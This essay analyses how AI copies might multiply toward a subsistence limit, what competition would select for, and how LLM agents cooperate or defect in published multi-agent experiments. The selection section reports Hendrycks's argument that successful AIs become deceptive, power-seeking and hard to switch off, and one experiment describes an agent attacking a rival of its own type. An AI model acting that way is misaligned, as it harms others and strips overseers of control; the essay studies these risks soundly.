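Suppose a million AIs do bookkeeping for $5 an hour each, and each costs $1 an hour to run, including the rent on its hardware. A new copy earns $4 an hour more than it costs, so anyone who can make one has a reason to. As copies multiply, the work left for each becomes less valuable. If pay halves whenever the number of workers quadruples, it falls to $1 an hour at 25 million workers. Another copy would then lose money, so the population stops growing. This is the subsistence limit, where each worker earns only enough to keep running. Total pay has risen from $5 million an hour to $25 million, even though each worker earns a fifth as much.

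*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She will have a copy made if she thinks its life would be worth living on its expected pay, even while it repays a loan for its hardware. A few such lawyers are enough to bring pay down to about the least that any of them would accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of her.

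Growth could also stop earlier, at what Hanson calls a values limit, if no capable upload thought it was worth making a copy at such low pay. Hanson expects this limit not to last, because the uploads who still want to copy themselves will multiply.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) estimates that almost all pay would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 people were competing for jobs. Pay would also have to cover training, as Hanson told Gizmodo, but copies can share that cost. If a million copies share training that costs a million dollars, each has to earn only one extra dollar. Even at this pay, workers would not have to go hungry or live in pain, because comfortable virtual surroundings are cheap.

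### The Sun's energy budget

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that in the long run, the main constraints are likely to be resources that investment can't expand, such as land and energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, enough to run 2 × 10^25 minds at 20 watts each if machines captured all of it. A population of one billion would reach that number in about 54 doublings.

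| Energy source | Power in watts | Minds at 20 watts each | Doublings from one billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World electricity supply today | 3.5 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 7 |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^15 | 23 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 54 |
| 10^22 stars like the Sun | 4 × 10^48 | 2 × 10^47 | 127 |

(The last row uses Moravec's figure for the number of stars in the visible universe.)

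At one doubling a month, 54 doublings take four and a half years. Nobody could build machinery around the Sun that fast, so the population would run short of power plants and chips much earlier. If better hardware cut the energy each mind needed to a millionth, the same sunlight would support a million times as many minds, but the population would reach that size after only 20 more doublings.

Expansion into space can't keep up either. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilization can occupy at most a sphere t light-years in radius. Its volume grows as t³, so it increases by a fraction 3/t each year. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a millennium. A population that grows by 1% a year grows faster than the sphere from year 300 onward. One that doubles every year does so after 4.3 years, about when the fastest possible ship could reach the nearest star.

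Even at 1% a year, 127 doublings take less than 9,000 years, while light from most of those stars takes billions of years to get here. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, Hanson similarly argues that growth cannot continue at familiar rates for another ten thousand years, and that incomes must eventually fall once the economy grows more slowly than the population can.

New territory would also help most of the population very little. In a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius, the outermost light-year contains only 0.3% of the volume, and an AI near the center would have to travel for at least a thousand years to reach it. Moravec therefore expected success to depend more and more on making better use of matter that somebody already holds.

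All this arithmetic gives upper limits. A population that can double every month doesn't have to.

### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, a narrower category than AI in general. The experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of various numbers of humans.

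| Humans matched | Median years after the first digital mind | Average years, without those who answered "never" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 498 |

Each row is about ten doublings beyond the one before. If we read the medians as a single forecast, the doubling time lengthens from about five weeks in the second year to six months by the end of the decade. But the medians come from separate questions, and the averages are much higher because a few experts expected growth to take centuries or longer. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Welfare capacity is only a rough guide to population, since one digital mind might have far more of it than a human.

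Some respondents assumed that digital minds would be as energy-efficient as people, and so thought energy would become a bottleneck only after such minds were numerous. At 20 watts each, a trillion of them would need 2 × 10^13 watts, about as much as humanity now uses from all sources.

Current chips are much less efficient than that. One response put the computation in a human brain at 10^15 operations per second, which takes about 700 watts at the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip. At 700 watts each, a trillion minds would need about 35 times humanity's present energy use, and even a billion would need a fifth of the world's electricity. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the power needed per mind would fall from 700 watts to 20 in about eleven years. Reaching a trillion minds within a decade, the median forecast, would therefore require a very large increase in energy supply, much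 better hardware, or minds that need less computation than a brain.

The respondents also named limits unrelated to physics. For example, demand for digital minds may be low, or governments may ban them or cap how many anyone can produce.

### What would competition select for?

Once a population is near its subsistence limit, small differences in efficiency can decide which members make more copies of themselves. Hanson expects selection to favor capable workers who accept low pay and value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to the uploads most likely to repay. Uploads who copied themselves too little, or too recklessly to recover the cost, would become a smaller share of the population.

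The losses would include any consumption that doesn't pay for itself in productivity, much of the fear of a copy's death, and probably the raising of children, because copying an experienced adult costs less than bringing up a child. In a review at Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the result would be even less like ordinary human life, because employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson is less troubled by near-subsistence pay, and points out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence too.

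Bostrom worries that competition could eliminate consciousness. In one scenario, uploads buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialized modules, because doing everything themselves is less efficient. Competitors gradually displace the uploads that keep their minds whole. The economy could end up full of intricate, intelligent systems, with no one able to enjoy the wealth. In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they do only repetitive work, and humor, love, games and art disappear. Bostrom presents both scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions.

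Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* generalizes the argument beyond uploads. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, some do, and the rest have to follow or lose. Afterward nobody has an advantage, and the thing they valued is gone. In one of Alexander's examples, rats live on an island with plenty of food and time for art. When the island fills up, the rats that spend all their time looking for food survive slightly more often than the artists, until no artists are left.

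Alexander lists four things that have held this process back: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can work, markets and elections that reward serving people's wishes, and institutions that enforce agreements. Technology could weaken all four. If minds were easy to copy, for instance, the copies would use up the spare resources.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the conclusion depends on complete selfishness, and that agents who are only 95% selfish might behave quite differently. Suppose this means that an AI values an hour of another's computing time at a twentieth of an hour of its own. In the dilemma of trading or arming, it would still arm, because it would gain 2 hours and count its trading partner's loss of 3 hours as only 0.15. But it would not pollute a shared resource to save itself an hour if 1,000 neighbors each lost 0.1 hours, because it would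 count the total harm as 5 hours. Slight concern for others can therefore prevent harm that is spread across many of them. Competition can still erode that concern, since an AI without it saves the hour and can use it to run more copies of itself.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selection to begin long before AIs reach a subsistence limit, because competition between companies and armies is enough to start it. An AI told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it will do better whenever breaking it brings an advantage, and competitors will imitate it. Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be deceptive, eager for power and hard to switch off, even if nobody designs them to be. People would lose control over what AIs do and over the design of later generations. Such AIs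 would be "selfish" only in the biological sense, as a cuckoo is when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest without meaning any harm.

### Who decides how many copies to make?

The company that owns an AI model can decide how many copies to run, although these arguments mostly rest on the assumption that no one can limit the population. The company also has a reason to stop adding copies early, because each new copy lowers what its other copies earn. Here is the bookkeeping example again, with each owner choosing the number of copies that earns it the most, given how many the other owners run.

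| Who can make copies | Copies | Pay per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner | 6 million | $2.00 |
| Two rival owners | 14 million | $1.33 |
| Ten rival owners | 23 million | $1.05 |
| Anyone | 25 million | $1.00 |

A single owner stops at a quarter of the number of copies that open competition would produce, but ten rivals produce most of that number. The limit on copying therefore depends on how many separate decision-makers there are. A large family of copies that shared one goal could behave like the single owner, and Hanson suggests that some families would centralize their decisions about copying to control prices. In every row of the table, a copy that works for an owner may receive only its running costs, since the owner can keep the rest of what it earns.

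Governments could also ban copying or tax it. Hanson prefers a tax, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out, and warns that a ban in one country would only delay uploads until another allowed them. *The Age of Em* adds that worldwide limits on copying would need strong surveillance. Large populations may be easier to monitor than small ones. A billion minds at 20 watts each would give off 20 billion watts of heat, as much as twenty large power stations produce, which would be hard to hide on Earth. A few thousand illegal copies would be easy to hide but would use little energy.

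A bigger difficulty is that restraint can slow growth. A region that taxes its most efficient AIs to support less efficient ones, for example, grows more slowly than a neighbor that doesn't. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could steer evolution for long, because it could put other things ahead of growth and no competitor would overtake it.

Secure property might protect the less competitive without such a singleton. Bostrom distinguishes agents who lose their resources from agents who own a shrinking share of a growing total. An AI with a secure claim to one percent of the Sun's output would keep 4 × 10^24 watts no matter how many copies its neighbors made, and it could stay rich if it limited its own numbers. Bostrom doubts that more powerful neighbors would respect the claim forever. Even if they did, he considers the shrinking share a disaster, because others would get resources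 that could have supported better lives.

### How quickly could selection work?

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Later AIs can resemble earlier ones without reproduction, because developers reuse designs and training data, and AIs can imitate one another.

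Exact copying may not remove all the variation. Bostrom accepts that software could check each copy against the original and make accidental mutations negligible. But AIs can also change by learning, or by combining modules in ways that have unexpected effects, and preventing all such change might require a society that never tried anything new. Checking copies also wouldn't help if some of the originals already wanted to multiply as fast as possible.

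The speed of selection depends on how much faster one type of AI copies itself than the others. Suppose one AI in a million puts all its surplus into copying, while the rest spend a tenth of theirs on art and double nine times for every ten times the first type does. After doubling 54 times, the first type will make up about 40 in a million. It needs around 200 doublings to make up half the population. If the other AIs didn't copy themselves at all, it would need only 20.

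So a mild taste for art could easily survive the growth phase. After that, the outcome depends on how often new copies replace old ones. If the single-minded type kept the same advantage, 200 rounds of replacement would take about eight days if the whole population turned over every hour, or 20,000 years if each mind kept its hardware for a century. Hendrycks is right that AI generations could be very short, but short generations speed up selection only if less successful minds lose their hardware to new copies.

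### Plankton and people

In the San Diego talk, Millidge questioned whether competition at the subsistence limit destroys everything of value. Plankton compete intensely for light in what looks like a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single best plankton has replaced the others. Millidge gave several reasons. An organism with limited energy can't be good at everything, so it does better by specializing. Each species creates opportunities for others, for instance as food. Selection is also often frequency-dependent, meaning a strategy becomes less successful as it becomes more common, because others adapt to exploit it.

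A standard game from evolutionary theory shows how two strategies can persist together when each does better than the other while it is rare, which is called frequency dependence. Suppose AIs repeatedly meet in pairs, with 4 hours of computing time available at each meeting. Two sharers get 2 hours each. A raider takes all 4 from a sharer. Two raiders fight over the 4 hours and use up 10 between them in the fight, which leaves each with −3 on average. When raiders are rare, they get more than sharers, but when they are common, they mostly meet one another and get less. The two strategies do equally well when 40% of the population are raiders. Everyone then averages 1.2 hours per meeting, compared with 2 if all were sharers.

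The sharers survive competition in this example, which supports Millidge, but so do the raiders. The plankton example has the same weakness. It shows that fierce competition can produce many ways of living, but it gives little evidence about whether any of them is worth having.

AIs might also end up less diverse than plankton, because a company can adopt a rival's whole design and a plankton cell can't. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and built its browser Edge on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

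Human history is better evidence for Millidge's view. Our ancestors lived close to subsistence for most of their existence, and they developed friendship, love, curiosity and a sense of fairness under those conditions. According to Millidge, these helped people cooperate and punish cheats, and groups that cooperated could defeat individuals who didn't. So scarcity doesn't rule out such values. AIs that depended on one another for long periods might develop similar values if they met the conditions for cooperation, such as roughly equal power.

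But people developed these values under circumstances that AIs may not share. Human children need years of care, and nobody can read a potential partner's mind. Dancing and joking may have lasted partly because they show off health and intelligence, which are hard to fake. Bostrom points out that uploads don't need to attract mates, and that an auditor might be able to inspect their abilities directly. Evolution can also make animals kind to their own group but cruel to outsiders. A male lion that cared for all cubs would have fewer offspring than one that killed his rivals' cubs. Hendrycks cites an estimate that such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths.

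Human experience therefore gives some reason to expect competing AIs to cooperate, but much less reason to expect them to keep the values their makers gave them.

### Does scarcity favor small minds?

Minds that use less energy seem to have an advantage when energy is short. Moravec imagined human minds in a computer network as divers in heavy suits among dolphins, because they would have to spend resources on simulated bodies and surroundings that the AIs around them did without. In his account, many would replace their parts one by one with more efficient programs, until little of the human was left.

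When minds have to buy their energy, those that earn more per unit of energy can outbid the others, and a large mind can be one of them. Suppose a 20-watt mind earns $1 an hour and a 2,000-watt mind earns $150. The large mind uses as much energy as a hundred small ones, which together earn $100, so it can outbid them. If it earned only $80, they would outbid it. The outcome depends largely on how easily the work can be divided among small minds.

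Being cheaper to copy doesn't necessarily make small minds multiply faster. A small mind that costs $1,000 to build and makes a profit of $100 a month can pay for a copy in ten months, and so can a large mind that costs $100,000 and makes $10,000 a month. Small minds do have an advantage when resources come in small amounts, since they can use a spare processor that would be useless to a large one.

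A mind can also save energy by slowing down. *The Age of Em* estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so an emulation at a thousandth of human speed would need about a thousandth of the power. The Sun could then support a thousand times as many minds, though they would do no more work in total. With reversible hardware, they could do more total work, so a shortage of energy would favor large, slow machines.

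Bostrom allows that single modules, minds about as complex as ours, and vast colonies of modules could all exist at once. Nobody knows whether human-sized minds would be among the efficient ones, since our size may suit only brains made of nerve cells.

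## How do AI agents behave in groups in experiments?

Theory doesn't settle whether AIs that are short of resources would share them or fight over them. Since 2024, researchers have run small experiments to test this. They give a group of AI agents a common resource, or a choice between helping the group and helping themselves, and record what happens. Usually all the agents run on the same language model but each earns its own payoff, so they are copies with separate interests, like two copies competing for computing time.

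### Two early tests

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues put five copies of a model in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, everyone sees all the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. The five agents can take 10 tons each month forever, but if each takes 12, they empty the lake in the third month. The test, called GovSim, has two other versions with the same arithmetic, one using pasture and the other clean river water.

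Fifteen models each did five 12-month runs of each version. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the whole year in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, while most smaller models used everything up in about a month.

These failures seem to come more from poor foresight than from greed. When the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the resource shrank, groups lasted four months longer on average. Models that were better at working out the safe catch in a separate test also lasted longer. Greed mattered in another version. After three months, a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, and the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

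*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether generosity could build up over generations. Twelve copies of a model start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent can give up some of its units, and the other receives twice as many. No pair meets twice, so giving can benefit the donor only through its reputation. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After each generation, six new agents replace the poorer half and write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

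Each model had five runs of ten generations. Cooperation grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in three runs but not in the other two. GPT-4o agents became poorer over the generations in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting improvement. In Claude's successful runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47% in the failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group is bound to fail if its first generation gives less than some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish this.

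Selection may not have caused these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may simply tend to shift advice in one direction when rewriting it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to address this problem.

### Does more reasoning make agents selfish?

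Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared them with ordinary models in a four-player game. Each player can keep its money or put it into a fund that doubles and pays out equally to all four. A contributor gets back half of what it puts in, so each player earns more by keeping its money, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single-round trials.

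| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

Groups of four then played ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mixture of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

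In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between ordinary and reasoning models in groups of seven copies over 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and could join either an institution where members could reward and punish one another or one where they could not. Ordinary models contributed about 14 to 19 tokens on average, and reasoning models about 5 to 13.

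But they also found that o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings per round still fell, from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, and the last figure is below the 40 each agent would get if nobody contributed. At the higher settings, the agents also punished more, relative to how often they rewarded.

Results from later models further weaken the link between reasoning and cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games in nearly 52,000 trials. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. But a developer's earlier models did not predict how much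 its later ones cooperated. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over several generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models. I think training choices are a more likely explanation than differences in ability, because these developers' models were all about equally good at games of pure competition and coordination.

In the tenth and last round, when no punishment could follow, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, although it had done so in most games through round nine. Both models would look cooperative to a nearby partner who could retaliate at once, but cooperation like Gemini's would be less reliable over distances that delay punishment.

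### Talk, contracts and punishment

When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussions from GovSim for the four most successful models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. A little over half of what the agents said in discussions was negotiation, and they mostly agreed on limits at or below the safe catch. The limits were not binding, but every agent could see who had broken one.

Enforceable agreements seem to produce more cooperation than the prospect of meeting again. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Contracts and mediators restored cooperation most effectively among capable models. Repeating the game helped much less when partners kept changing, as theory predicts.

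The option to punish helped some groups of agents and hurt others. In a variant of the donor game, agents could spend units to destroy twice as many of another agent's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average than without the option, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

### Copies and mixed groups

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in teams of five copies of the same model, and then one team of five different models. The agents move around a grid, see only what is near them and cannot send messages. In one game, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. In the other, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an orchard picked bare never recovers. Each team played three versions of each game, with five trials per version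 and up to 400 steps per trial. The agents could keep notes from one trial to the next.

In the river game, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. Some wrote that they could rely on the others to clean and concentrate on picking apples. In the orchard game, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted much longer than the rest because they worked out that they should wait for regrowth, but almost all of them stopped waiting from the third trial on. One, whose rivals were copies of the same model, noted, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

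In the mixed team, Claude kept cleaning the river while two of its partners almost stopped. One agent can clean the river for everyone, and the team did better than any team of copies except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself. In the orchard, one agent's restraint can't save the trees if the other four keep eating. Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed team stripped the trees as quickly as the weaker models did.

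Mixed groups can also fail because their members have different habits. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund missed its target of 120, a disaster wiped out everyone's savings with a probability the players knew. The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models, playing ten games for each condition.

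Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 units nearly every time and always reached the target. When the group included one Qwen3-235B agent, it reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had contributed nothing extra to make up for it. Copies of Grok 4.20 contributed so much more than needed that they could still reach the target with the same shortfall.

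Groups of six Qwen copies reached the target in 2% of games, since nearly all of the copies skipped the last round together. Every failed group would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move. Mismatched behavior can make a mixed group fail, but a group of copies can also fail because all six make the same mistake.

### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups too large for ordinary experiments by having three models write strategies in words and then turn them into programs. For each game, they asked each model for 512 strategies that served the group and 512 selfish ones. The programs played for 20 rounds and could use only the number of others that had cooperated in earlier rounds.

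The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of users with higher earnings. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. Here is how well the groups did at the end, where 0% is the worst possible total for the group and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common fund that doubles | 65% | 4% |
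| A disaster that half the group must pay to prevent | 57% | 23% |
| A resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Much of this collapse follows from the rules. Each unit an agent contributes to the common fund returns half a unit to that agent in a group of 4, but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Cooperators in large groups also have less chance to benefit from one another. If half the users want cooperative strategies, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of consisting entirely of cooperators, and such a group does well enough to attract imitators. For a group of 64, the chance of having only cooperators is 1 in 18 billion billion.

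Increasing group size did much less harm when every agent aimed to benefit the group. In the game with a regrowing resource, groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's cooperative strategies did well at every size up to 256, but groups of 64 using Gemini's reached only half the best possible score. Large groups can therefore avoid ruining a resource if their members share a goal and use strategies that work at that scale.

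A larger population can help cooperation if the groups within it stay small. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to simulate agents that imitate high earners. When the whole population was six agents, imitation favored Qwen, because the agent that contributes least always earns the most within its group. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups of six, and a moderate or high risk of disaster, imitation favored Gemini, because an agent that ruins its own group then earns less than agents in groups that succeed.

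### When resources run short

There is less evidence about how agents behave when resources are scarce than about whether they overuse plentiful ones. Li and Shirado noticed in preliminary trials that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more to give, so they kept resources low in their repeated games. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), populations with altruistic instructions did better in a harsh environment than selfish or half-selfish ones. In a rich environment, a mixed population did better overall, although among larger models the altruists again did better.

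*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a case that shows how scarcity can divide agents of the same kind. Two agents had instructions that stressed their own survival and reproduction but didn't require them to attack other selfish agents. One reasoned that the other was the most dangerous agent present because they were the same type and would compete for the same niche. It attacked repeatedly while its victim tried to arrange joint hunts with a group of more moral agents, who ignored it. The group later killed the attacker, which by then had no allies. This is a single episode, and the mention of reproduction in the instructions may have prompted the rivalry.

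Models also differ in how they behave when resources are plentiful. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world with room for 60 agents, which could share energy or attack one another. Once they had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1 mini agents stayed near it, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

### Would a system trained alone cooperate?

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the usual way of building AI prepares it poorly for living among others. The paper calls a system "solipsistic" if its developers treat the world as something that doesn't react to the system. Most training fits this description, because a fixed collection of text, a frozen reward model and a benchmark stay the same however the system behaves.

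In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the system takes action a in state s. This probability doesn't depend on the system's overall policy, π. Once the system is in use, however, people, institutions and other AIs notice its policy and change their behavior, so the probabilities come to depend on π. The harder a system exploits an old pattern, the more reason others have to break it, which Trivedi and colleagues call self-undermining.

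In one hypothetical scenario, three booking AIs make fake restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every AI has done its job well by its own measure.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence could not predict the reactions, because its arrival creates situations with no precedent, others will respond to being predicted, and there are too many possible combinations. They add that people may reject even a correct decision if they had no part in it. They also doubt that competition will weed out uncooperative AIs, because this requires repeated dealings between identifiable partners, which AI systems often lack.

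The claim is less dramatic than the title suggests, because the paper uses "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. A system could fail at this without any intent to cheat.

The paper cites earlier work as evidence, including studies of recommendation systems that increase polarization and of automated trading in the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash". It also cites experiments in which competing AI pricing agents learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude. These cases show that systems can do their own jobs well and still produce bad results together. They don't show that training with responsive partners would prevent this, and the paper reports no experiment that compares training with and without such partners.

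The group experiments partly support the argument. Huynh and colleagues placed models in groups with five scripted partners who always contributed nothing, so the group could never reach its target. The best strategy was to contribute nothing throughout, but no model did this, and Qwen and Grok kept contributing even after success had become arithmetically impossible. On the other hand, Claude Opus 5.5 watched which cleaning tools its partners used and chose one that complemented them. The wide differences between developers' models also suggest that current training methods can produce both cooperative and uncooperative models.

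### Two million agents on a forum

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow through societies of agents, and they see Moltbook as an "embryonic" form of that future.

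*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the total number of interactions on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, grows with the network about as it does among people. But the agents form tight clusters while the best-connected ones deal mainly with poorly connected ones, a combination that is unusual in human networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of the forum's posts received almost 97% of all upvotes.

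*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two readings of such patterns. The agents may be superficially imitating social media without any sustained exchange, or they may have a social life very different from ours. It is also uncertain how much of the activity came from AIs acting by themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title calls Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control".

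The forum's main weakness as evidence about cooperation is that agents give up almost nothing to post or vote. They share no resource that they could deplete, such as a lake, and an agent that ignores the others loses nothing.

### How far do the results carry over?

A model in one of these games can contribute by default rather than in response to incentives. Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk of disaster, where paying into the fund helped nobody, and four of the five models still paid. Several models could correctly identify which strategy would earn more at a given level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

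Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. In the games without risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18 of its 40 units under neutral wording. When the instructions added that only its own final payoff mattered, it paid 0.3. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation in a common-fund game collapsed faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than when they were in English.

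The models' training data also includes a great deal about people playing these games. Li and Shirado didn't tell the agents that their game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from the research literature that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. But imitating human text doesn't reliably reproduce the behavior of human groups. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents matched the overall course of cooperation in a human experiment but not the way individual people had behaved. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) found that payoffs with lasting consequences changed what agents did, yet nearly all the agents in a population still behaved alike. Human groups in such games, by contrast, usually include some free riders.

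The stakes are low because a token is just a number in the agent's instructions, and losing it doesn't slow the agent's thinking or shorten its existence. An AI whose hardware depended on the outcome might behave quite differently, particularly if its training had given it reasons to keep running.

None of these experiments varied how long news of a move takes to travel, so they don't test whether late punishment makes AIs less cooperative. The closest evidence on this comes from the students in Friedman and Oprea's one-minute games. The experiments also didn't make agents use their own resources for computing. The closest cases are o3-mini's settings and a test in which Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in up to 15 steps and saw its cooperation fall from 96% to 33%. In both cases the researchers chose how much the agent would think, whereas an AI competing for energy would have to weigh each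 extra step of thought against other uses of that energy.

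## Can copies stay united across great distances?

An AI that sends copies of itself to other planets and stars soon stops being one mind, because the copies can't share memories or react together quickly enough. They could still act as one agent if they kept pursuing the same goals. How hard that is depends partly on how long they wait to hear from one another. The table uses Hippke's distances for Mars and the Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

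| Where the copy is | Wait for an answer from Earth | How long it seems at 1,000 times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 4 days |
| Mars at its farthest | 44 minutes | 1 month |
| Kuiper belt | 8 to 14 hours | 11 to 19 months |
| Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years | 8,700 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

A fast copy on Mars would wait about as long, in subjective time, for a reply from Earth as a person waits for a reply by post. A copy at Alpha Centauri would experience more time between sending a question and receiving the answer than has passed since people invented writing.

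Copies could make the wait for a reply seem shorter by running slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, a signal's round trip to Alpha Centauri would seem to take about three days. If copies drift apart because of what they think and learn, slow ones would also drift less each year, and a copy switched off during the voyage would arrive exactly as it left. But a slow colony would be at a disadvantage against any rival that ran fast.

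### How copies grow apart

A copy near another star has to learn about things that nobody at home has seen. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) points out that this learning could also change the copy's goals if they are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be.

Copies may also redesign themselves to suit local conditions. Each has to judge for itself whether its new version still has the same goals, because it can't wait thousands of subjective years for Earth to check. If each redesign preserved 99.9% of the original goals and the losses compounded, about 37% would remain after a thousand redesigns.

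Copying errors are another source of change. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a theoretical machine that builds copies of itself from stored instructions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if an outside disturbance alters such a machine and its descendants inherit the change, natural selection can begin.

Copies can get worse even if their software never changes. A probe with slightly inaccurate tools builds a probe with slightly worse tools, and so on. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes a toy model in which each generation loses 5% of its ability to function, takes longer to reproduce as it declines, and stops reproducing below 10%. With stars five light-years apart, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light-years.

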